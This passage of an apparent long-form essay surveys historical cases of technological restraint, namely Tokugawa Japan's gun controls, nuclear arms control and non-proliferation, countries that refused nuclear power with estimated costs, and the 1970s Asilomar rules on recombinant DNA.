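The Tokugawa shoguns focused on controlling who made guns. In 1607 they required gunsmiths to gather in Nagahama, the district around the gunmaking village of Kunitomo, and to get approval from Edo for every order. A magistrate supervised the smiths, who received a stipend even when they made nothing, to discourage secret sales. From the 1630s the shoguns also forbade Japanese people to go abroad or return, on pain of death, and confined the few remaining foreign traders to supervised areas. These controls made it hard for a lord to rearm by buying guns at home or overseas.

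Some lords evaded the rules. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, published by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking. He then set up a hidden gun works that ran until the nineteenth century.

### Counting the guns

Gun production did fall, but later than Perrin implies. The figures for Sakai, a port near Osaka and one of the main gunmaking towns, show both a boom and a collapse under the Tokugawa. Enomoto's figures show that the number of guns in villages sometimes rose.

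| Place | Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai | Guns made per year | about 290 in the 1620s | about 2,500 in the 1660s |
| Sakai | Gunsmiths | 67 in 1695 | about 20 in 1715 |
| Kumamoto domain (major parts) | Guns held by villagers | 1,630 in 1634 | 2,173 in 1641 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | Guns held by villagers | 436 in 1745 | 586 in 1836 |

Published figures for Sakai's gun output around 1700 range from fewer than fifty a year to about five hundred, so the only safe conclusion is that output had fallen far below its peak.

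The pseudonymous blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, reports that by 1673 the government had a standing order at Nagahama for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, which later fell to 35 and 250. Other accounts treat almost the same numbers as totals for 1625 to 1673 and 1706 to 1714. The second period is so much shorter that these totals would mean output rose from about 8 guns a year to about 32, but everyone agrees that it fell, so the blogger's reading is more plausible.

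Guns lasted a long time, so many remained in Japan after production fell. One estimate, based on the number of samurai, puts 150,000 to 200,000 in circulation during the Tokugawa period. The true figure could be much higher, because farmers and hunters owned many of the guns.

In 1687 the villagers of Matsumoto, a mountain domain in central Japan, had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. Enomoto cites this as evidence that the shoguns did not disarm the peasants. Villagers clearly had many guns, but officials were also confiscating them in large numbers. A breakdown of what appears to be the same survey shows that officials took 500 of the 1,040 guns they found and let villagers keep 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. In Kishū, a larger domain, officials confiscated 8,013 guns and left 6,994.

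Perrin's defenders can cite his quotation from John Rodgers, an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and wrote that the islanders "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms". The remark is weak evidence against surveys that counted guns by the thousand, because it records a foreigner's impression of one small island.

### Did the shoguns suppress guns, or did peace make them useless?

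Historians also disagree about why production fell. Lupusyonderboy quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman, who wrote, "Guns went out of style because war ended." Alexander Astroth replies that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation, and that its restrictions kept the lords from obtaining guns at home or abroad.

Gun production at Sakai grew for about half a century after the Tokugawa defeated their last great rivals in 1615, although it should have declined soon afterward if peace alone had removed the demand. It dropped most steeply after two rounds of gun control, around Edo from 1657 and nationwide in the 1680s. The stipends also support Astroth, since a government has little reason to pay smiths to stay idle if nobody wants to buy from them.

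Demand for guns also revived when the rules allowed it. The smiths of Kunitomo could not take private commissions until 1731, and those of Sakai could not until 1746. The Inoue family of Sakai gunmakers left more than 20,000 documents and other records. Sakai City (2024) studied them with Kansai University and found that the family's new orders for guns were increasing in the late Tokugawa period. In *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, a computer reconstruction of matchlock making, Hayashi (2024) notes that Sakai's older gunmaking houses were declining over the same period. The Inoue family may have taken its rivals' customers, so its records do not show that the whole industry recovered.

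Gun production also fell less nationally than it did at Sakai and Kunitomo, because village customers had turned to local gunsmiths, some of whom worked illegally. Astroth therefore seems right that policy held production down, but peace made that policy much easier to maintain. A lord who expected a war would have taken far greater risks to get guns than the lord of Sendai did.

The shoguns kept their own arsenals of guns and made it hard for anyone else to build one. Unlike the Catholic kings who tried to control printing, they succeeded, keeping modern armaments from their rivals for more than two centuries. They could do this because they ruled the whole country in which their rivals lived. They made the lords spend alternate years in Edo, where the lords' wives and heirs had to live permanently as hostages, and guards on the roads searched travellers for smuggled guns.

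### A farm implement and a badge of rank

Most villagers used guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. David Howell argues that people saw these guns as farm implements for most of the period. Enomoto credits him as one of the few historians writing in English to reject Perrin's account. In 1637–38, some 14,000 villagers rose up and fought the shogunate's forces. Afterward, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate replaced him, and in 1639 the new lord gave the guns back.

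Villages handled most of the day-to-day control of guns. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to the lord, and the village kept track of who was using it. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. His village judged him selfish and gave it to someone more trustworthy. Villagers also sealed guns not in use and reported repairs to the domain.

A law of 1610 threatened to wipe out an entire village if its people used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also came to an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. The understanding lasted because a lord who shot his own farmers could lose his authority over them, and farmers who protested usually wanted lower taxes, not a new lord.

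Control of guns weakened in the nineteenth century, as more people lost their land and some joined armed gangs. In the late 1830s officials searched the region around Edo for unregistered guns, promising not to punish owners who came forward. Most of the guns were for ordinary farm use. By the 1860s villages were using their guns against the gangs, and some asked the authorities for military training.

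Samurai kept their guns as well. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro 2012) shows that warriors made shooting one of the traditional martial arts, founded schools to teach it, and carried guns in weddings, funerals and parades. In the 1820s a Dutch trader watched the governor of Nagasaki set out on a hunt with so many matchlocks, their fuses lit, that it looked like a military inspection. Lauro concludes that guns helped the warrior elite display its authority when it had no wars to fight. This is hard to reconcile with Perrin's picture of samurai who despised the gun.

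Perrin was closer to the truth about innovation. The Japanese had known since 1643 about the flintlock, which strikes a spark and needs no burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it never replaced the matchlock. Kunitomo's smiths made improvements, such as lighter barrels and locks held together with screws, but a Japanese gun of 1840 still worked much like one of 1600. Farmers who used guns to scare boar and samurai who carried them in parades had little need for anything better.

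The restrictions on guns lasted longest where people had a substitute. Swords and spears were good enough for keeping order in a country where nobody fought with guns. But farmers had nothing as good as a gun for driving off boar, and in the eighteenth century the authorities encouraged them to request as many as they needed to protect their crops.

### Rearmament after 1853

For two centuries no foreign power challenged this arrangement. In *How to Get Rich*, the geographer Jared Diamond argues that only an isolated country could have abandoned guns, because a European prince who banned them would soon have lost to a neighbor or changed his mind. He gives no example of such a prince, and he repeats the myth that Japan had no guns left by the time the Americans came. But isolation explains why the shoguns could fall so far behind in weapons without suffering for it, as Allan Dafoe's theory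 of military competition would predict. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan was surrounded by the same sea in the sixteenth century, when its lords were arming as fast as they could. The peace also depended on a single government strong enough to stop them.

News of China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War of 1839–42 prompted some Japanese gunners to study Western methods. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate could not resist. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets at an armoury in Edo, and by 1861 contractors had made 8,000, according to the University of Tokyo historian Toru Hoya. Japan still had skilled metalworkers, who could copy foreign designs without repeating two centuries of research.

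The design they copied, a Dutch musket of 1845, was already becoming outdated. Hoya cites a test in which 20 men each fired ten shots at a large target 400 yards away. With smoothbore muskets they hit it 9 times out of 200, and with the new Minié rifles, whose grooved barrels made the bullet spin, they hit it 105 times. In 1865, matchlocks did even worse in a contest before the lord of Satsuma, a powerful southern domain. At 200 yards, a master of the matchlock and his best pupils mostly missed a metal plate about three feet across, and their few hits left faint white marks. An 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle sent every bullet halfway through the metal.

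Rearmament destroyed the shogunate's monopoly. The shogunate had too little money to defend the coast alone, so it urged the lords to make guns, after two centuries of trying to stop them. Satsuma bought some 6,600 foreign guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Chōshū, another domain hostile to the Tokugawa, equipped its troops with rifles and stopped using spears entirely. A samurai who watched them fight in 1866 admired how they scattered, took cover and reloaded without standing up. In the civil war of 1868–69 the two domains led the army that defeated the shogunate, and in 1873 the new government introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's special role as the country's soldiers.

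Japan's late start led to unequal treaties and a civil war, but the country kept its independence. The Tokugawa lost power, but the policy had worked for them for about 250 years, longer than most governments last.

The new government did not ban guns either. Its 1872 rules required licences for military-style firearms but exempted hunting guns. Enomoto traces Japan's strict gun control today to the Allied occupation after the Second World War, when American commanders ordered the Japanese authorities to disarm the population. By the end of March 1946, the police had collected more than 384,000 hunting rifles and almost 900,000 Japanese swords.

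## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

In November 1945, American troops occupying Japan broke up the country's cyclotrons, machines for nuclear physics research, and dumped the pieces in the sea. American scientists protested that nobody could build a bomb with a cyclotron, and the War Department later admitted the order was a mistake. Since then, people have found it hard to separate harmless nuclear work from dangerous work.

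Nuclear weapons and nuclear power use the same reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. A reactor holds the reaction steady and uses the heat to make electricity, while a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows apart, in about a millionth of a second. A state can have either without the other. Japan has reactors but no bombs, and Israel has bombs but no nuclear power stations.

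Comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power tests the claim by Barnett and colleagues that restraint works only where there is a substitute. They argue that other fuels can replace a reactor, but nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does. If they are right, we would expect states to refuse reactors often and nuclear weapons hardly ever.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had fewer than ten. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, worked out a plan for how the world might do without nuclear weapons. Its members, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not trust inspection alone, because a government could divert uranium from any plant it controlled. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous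 plant. The discovery of any enrichment plant under a national government's control would then be enough to raise the alarm.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the control system was working.

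Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then discuss supervision. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners and stopped its own research while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was arming. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

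Perhaps no plan would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained the American design. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, just as the talks were starting, and Baruch would not compromise on the veto. The failure is good evidence for Allan Dafoe's view of military competition, since two rivals that distrusted each other both wanted a weapon that could decide a war. It fits the Collingridge dilemma badly, because in 1946 people already knew the weapon's main effect and there were very few bombs to give up, yet they still could not agree.

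### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

Twenty years later governments settled for the more modest aim of stopping the bomb from spreading further. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (at first the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. About 190 states have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, as the treaty permits on three months' notice.

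Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that treaty members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. A government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the amounts with the plant's records. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency takes to be 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. At first they mostly visited declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had been inspecting. Since 1997, many states have therefore accepted a further agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites.

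Uranium is difficult to police because the same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, the kind that readily splits. Ordinary reactor fuel is about 4.5 per cent uranium-235, so to make it an enrichment plant has to remove about 845 of the other atoms, leaving the seven among about 155. To reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons, the plant has to remove only about 147 more. As engineers measure effort, enriching uranium for a power station takes roughly 70 per cent of the work needed to enrich it for a weapon. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025.

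Plutonium forms in the fuel of any uranium reactor, but nobody can use it in a bomb without separating it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or separation. Since the 1970s, the main exporters of nuclear equipment have agreed among themselves to be very reluctant to sell either technology.

A state that gives up the bomb also wants to know who will protect it. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, with nuclear weapons if necessary. When South Korea and Taiwan worked on their own bombs in the 1970s, American officials pressed both to stop, and South Korea risked losing that protection. Ukraine received a weaker guarantee. In 1994 it agreed to hand over the Moscow-controlled Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect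 its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In fact, China joined the four in 1964, Israel probably had a bomb by 1967, and India tested a device in 1974. There are now nine nuclear-armed states, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

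The treaty does not account for the whole difference. Kennedy was warning about what could happen if efforts at control failed. Many countries that could have built a bomb had no enemy against whom it would have been useful, and Sweden, which had done serious work on one, was winding down its programme before the treaty existed. Still, around thirty states have explored nuclear weapons or tried to build them, and most stopped. In the 1990s Argentina and Brazil, which had run rival programmes, began to inspect each other's plants.

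### South Africa takes its bombs apart

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. Its white minority government decided in the 1970s to make a small number. Cuban troops had arrived in Angola, to the north, and apartheid had left the country without allies that would promise to defend it. South Africa enriched its own uranium at a plant near Pretoria, and by 1989 it had six finished bombs of a simple design and part of a seventh. The government hoped to use them to get Western governments to step in, not to win a war. If an invasion threatened, it planned to hint to those governments that it had the bomb and then, if necessary, to test one.

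F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the programme. The enrichment plant closed in February 1990. Over the next year and a half, technicians took the bombs apart one at a time, melted down the uranium and destroyed the drawings. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors then went through the plant's operating records to work out how much uranium it could have produced, and found no sign that any was missing.

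By 1989 the bombs had become much less useful to the South African government. The Cold War was ending, and under an agreement of December 1988 Cuba was withdrawing its troops and neighbouring Namibia was becoming independent. The government also wanted foreign trade and recognition, and giving up the programme helped with both. Some critics suspect that de Klerk also did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the weapons. He denied it, but the timing makes the suspicion hard to dismiss.

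A few South African officials could decide all this in secret, with no large nuclear force or weapons industry to resist them. The country had nothing to replace the bomb, but it no longer had much reason to want one. It has kept to the decision for 35 years, although it retained enough uranium for several new bombs, under international inspection.

### Arms control after New START

The great powers have reduced their arsenals, but none has given them up. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. At the height of the Cold War, each had pointed about 12,000 at the other, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about weapon movements. The inspections stopped during the covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended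 its participation in 2023. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the US State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit only slightly, if at all.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia then said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Within days, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun to load more missiles onto some submarines. A few Cold War agreements on preventing accidental war remain in force. But by October, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the two countries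 had, for the first time since the 1970s, no treaty limiting their arsenals, no talks on a new one and no unwritten understanding.

China is the main obstacle to a new treaty. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. NTI, an American arms control group, points out that China has never accepted a limit on its long-range nuclear weapons. The United States does not want to accept limits while China expands its arsenal. China has long replied that the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, must make deep cuts first. Countries also disagreed in 1946 about who should act first.

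Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits on weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia cut first, which might leave room to negotiate limits. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three could warn one another before launching missiles, as one of the more realistic next steps. Russia already has such agreements with each of the other two.

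Military planning is moving in the opposite direction. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to rely more on short-range nuclear weapons and options for limited use, and that this could also weaken the case for a larger long-range force. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had about 9,745 usable warheads in January, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. France has ordered an increase. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, which SIPRI's director called another blow to the bargain behind the treaty.

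Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* quotes Trump as saying after the summit that once a country has nuclear weapons "it's very hard not to have them". This is takeover by dependence. The weapons do what their owners order, at least while people rather than software decide whether to launch, but each owner believes it could not bear the consequences of giving them up while its rivals keep theirs. South Africa could give up its weapons because it had no nuclear-armed rival.

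### Three countries that refused nuclear power

Austrians voted against starting up a finished nuclear reactor in a referendum on 5 November 1978. Bruno Kreisky's government had built the reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and called the vote. The No side won with 50.5 per cent, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office, and in December parliament banned nuclear power stations. The ban has been part of the constitution since 1999.

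Austria could manage without the Zwentendorf reactor because hydropower supplies more than half of its electricity. The utilities also built a coal-fired power station a few kilometres away, which used the power lines meant for the reactor. Austria also imports electricity, some of it from neighbours that run reactors, so it gets part of the benefit of nuclear power, much as an Amish household that won't own a car can still hire a driver.

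Italy had four nuclear power stations when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. In November 1987, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and 70 to 80 per cent took the anti-nuclear side on each. All four stations had closed by 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. Italy relied on gas and imported electricity, much of it from French reactors.

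German governments repeatedly changed course on nuclear power. Opponents occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, in 1975, and the movement that grew from such protests helped found the Green Party. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a slow exit around 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, when they produced a little over a fifth of the country's electricity. It reversed that decision months later, after the Fukushima accident, closing eight of the 17 reactors in 2011 and promising to close the rest by the end of 2022. The loss of much of Germany's gas supply after Russia invaded Ukraine delayed the final closures by only a few months, and the last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023.

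These governments had little trouble enforcing their refusal of nuclear power, because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret or run one without a licence.

### What refusal cost, in money and lives

Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 AI Impacts case study of nuclear power collects estimates for several countries. The figures below are yearly.

| Case | Direct cost | Climate damage | Early deaths from air pollution |
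|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, after closing half its reactors | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | 1,100 |
| United States, if nuclear replaced coal for a fifth of electricity | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 |
| United States, if nuclear replaced gas for a fifth of electricity | close to zero | $20 billion | 2,000 |
| Italy, since its first referendum | €1.8 billion | not estimated | not estimated |

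The most careful figures are the German ones, from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly records from power stations to model which plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had filled most of the gap, and estimated the deaths caused by the extra smoke. They weighed these costs against the $0.2 billion a year saved on nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

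The estimate assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as much without Germany's nuclear exit. If the exit encouraged Germany to build more of both, it cost less than estimated. German coal plants produced less than half as much electricity in 2024 as in 2010, but reactors that were already built and paid for could have replaced even more coal.

Heninger began with a US price of $150 per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, of which about 80 per cent, or $120, pays for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, which would reduce construction to $30 and the total to $60. After comparing this with various estimates for coal, Heninger assumed that nuclear power could be $20 cheaper. For a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the saving would be $16 billion a year.

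Nobody knows whether the United States could build at Korean prices. The estimate of deaths is also too high for today. It is based on 25 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours of coal power, but American coal plants have become much cleaner. Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed about 1,600 deaths among older Americans to fine particles from coal plants in 2020, compared with more than 43,000 a year between 1999 and 2007. The 2020 figure is about two deaths per billion kilowatt-hours. The restraint probably caused far more deaths in the 1990s than it does now.

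The Italian figure is the weakest. It is based on a remark by the pro-nuclear government of 2008 that the first referendum had cost the country more than €50 billion. Spread over the 21 years between the referendum and the remark, that is about €2.4 billion a year, not €1.8 billion. The government was also promoting its own plan for reactors at the time.

### Protests, accidents and politicians

AI Impacts draws three main lessons about how countries came to refuse nuclear power. The first is that local protest can grow into a national movement. Examples include Wyhl and Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, where protesters stopped a planned reactor in the early 1960s. Groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists later carried on the campaign across the United States. They never won a national ban, but safety rules became stricter and often changed while plants were being built. Reactors begun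 in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether campaigners intended this or regulators simply had no reason to care if anyone built reactors.

Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity made the next reactors cheaper, as has since happened with solar panels. AI Impacts argues that opposition and regulation then slowed construction so much that engineers stopped learning how to build cheaply, and that high costs then discouraged further orders.

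Regulation is only part of the explanation. Costs rose in most countries, including some with much weaker protest movements. American utilities were also cancelling orders well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. Part of the apparent restraint was companies declining to make a poor investment.

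The second lesson is that accidents act as warnings, even when they kill few people. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident ended nuclear power in Germany and stopped its return in Italy. But accidents do not determine whether a country accepts nuclear power. Austria voted against it before any of the famous accidents, and Ukraine, where Chernobyl is, went on to get more than 40 per cent of its electricity from reactors.

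Political decisions are the third factor, and they explain most of the differences between countries. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government announced a large reactor programme without a debate in parliament, and reactors now supply about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. Germany and Italy could buy much the same fuels and designs, but their voters and parties led them to choose differently.

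AI Impacts classes nuclear power as a temptation that some countries resisted, and puts the resulting loss at $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Under its definition of a temptation, the harms that deter people should fall mainly on others. That is doubtful here, since the protesters at Wyhl were wine growers and farmers who feared for their own land. Much of the benefit would also have gone to the public rather than to any company, as with the covid trials.

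### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 AI Impacts listed Belgium, Switzerland, Taiwan and Spain among the countries phasing out nuclear power. The Belgian parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. In August 2025 the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and three months later 74 per cent of voters in a referendum backed restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Spain still planned to phase out nuclear power, but the owners of its oldest working plant asked to run it for longer.

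Countries that had refused for decades began to reconsider too. Denmark, which ruled out nuclear power in 1985, announced a study of small modern reactors. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 that would allow new reactors. In January 2026 the company that had run the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan, its first restart since the accident.

Expensive gas after the invasion of Ukraine and the wish to burn less coal explain much of the renewed interest in nuclear power. American technology companies have added to demand because they need power for data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities may oppose plants that bring them risk and little money. Local protest could therefore stop reactors, as it did at Bodega Bay.

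Most of these reversals have changed laws or plans but have not yet produced electricity, and Austria has kept its ban. Refusing nuclear power also becomes harder to reverse over time, because engineers retire and suppliers close. In January 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake, but three months earlier a demolition crew had blown up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once the site of Germany's largest nuclear power station.

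### How much a substitute explains

Barnett and colleagues are right that having a substitute made it possible to refuse nuclear power. The type of substitute also helps explain how long countries kept refusing. Austria had hydropower and has not changed its position, while Belgium and Italy depended heavily on gas and reconsidered when it became expensive. But substitutes do not explain why France built reactors and Austria did not start the one it had. Governments had a real choice, and some made it at great expense.

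The bomb is a harder case for their argument. No other weapon equals it, yet more than 180 states do not have one. The argument can account for Japan and South Korea, because American protection substitutes for a bomb of their own, but that does not explain Brazil, Argentina or South Africa. Those three no longer faced an enemy that made the bomb seem necessary. Most of the states that built it after 1964 did face one, and lacked an ally they trusted to protect them. So military competition does push threatened states towards the bomb, but it threatens far fewer states than Kennedy feared.

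Never building nuclear weapons is much easier than giving them up, but a state that refuses them may still come close to having them. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium separated from the fuel of its power stations, some of it stored in Britain and France. That is enough for about 5,000 bombs at 8 kg each. Japan has left the plutonium under inspection and built no bombs, partly because it trusts the United States to defend it.

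## Genetic engineering and human cloning

Governments decided which countries would have nuclear reactors and bombs, but in genetic engineering the scientists who invented a technique were the first to restrict it, before it had harmed anyone.

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. For example, they use one enzyme to cut out a toad's gene and another to join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the plasmid and its toad gene every time it divides. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed the method in California in 1973.

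Early genetic engineering experiments usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into it. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Much recombinant DNA research could continue, although Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, describes the letter as a call for a moratorium on such research. Boyer and Cohen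 were among the 11 who signed, even though they had more to gain from the technique than almost anyone. The request had no legal force, yet no scientist is known to have defied it. The field was small, and anyone who did so would have needed colleagues in it to review their papers and grant applications.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They described four levels of precaution, each adding to the one before.

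| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Copying unidentified pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria | Gloves; low air pressure, so that air flows into the room; weakened bacteria |
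| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks; showers on leaving; filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

Berg and colleagues trusted weakened bacteria most. Air locks and gloves work only if people use them properly, but a strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory will die even if someone drops the flask. The group insisted that researchers test such strains before relying on them.

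The participants agreed to defer experiments that involved copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying genes for toxins, or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

Berg and colleagues also planned to revise the scheme. A piece of human DNA might contain a hidden virus, so researchers had to handle it at the moderate level. Once they had identified the piece and found it harmless, they could use a lower level. Berg and colleagues wanted annual meetings to reassess the risks, and recognised that many might turn out to be smaller than they feared.

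### How the rules loosened

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules for genetic engineering research in 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* says the meeting provided the model for these rules. They bound only researchers who took federal money, which included most university scientists. In 1977 a team in San Francisco copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but *Science* still reported the breach, and it came before a Senate committee.

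Evidence of safety soon emerged. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, after decades in dishes, could hardly colonise a human gut, let alone start an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then did one of the experiments that people had feared. In a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria rarely if ever infected the mice, although a tiny dose of the virus itself reliably did.

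The NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments from them by the early 1980s. In October 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, which grew in vats far larger than ten litres.

The pause lasted seven months, and scientists gave up almost nothing for good, so Asilomar is poor evidence that a profession will refuse something it badly wants. But the scientists had never meant to refuse the technique. They used the delay to breed weaker bacteria and find out how dangerous the work was, much as David Collingridge later advised when he recommended choices whose errors come to light quickly and cheaply. They succeeded by the definition of selective adoption, which includes delays and limits.

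It is harder to tell whether they would have tightened the rules as readily as they loosened them, because nearly everyone who assessed the evidence wanted to continue the research. The mouse experiment was a fair test, since it could have come out the other way, but nobody knows how the profession would have reacted if the mice had become sick.

Critics objected to who made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. Journalists attended, but hardly anyone represented laboratory technicians, neighbours or the wider public. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, treating a new power over living things as a problem of laboratory safety. In their defence, they had four days and a specific question to answer, and a debate about the future of humanity might have produced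 no rules.

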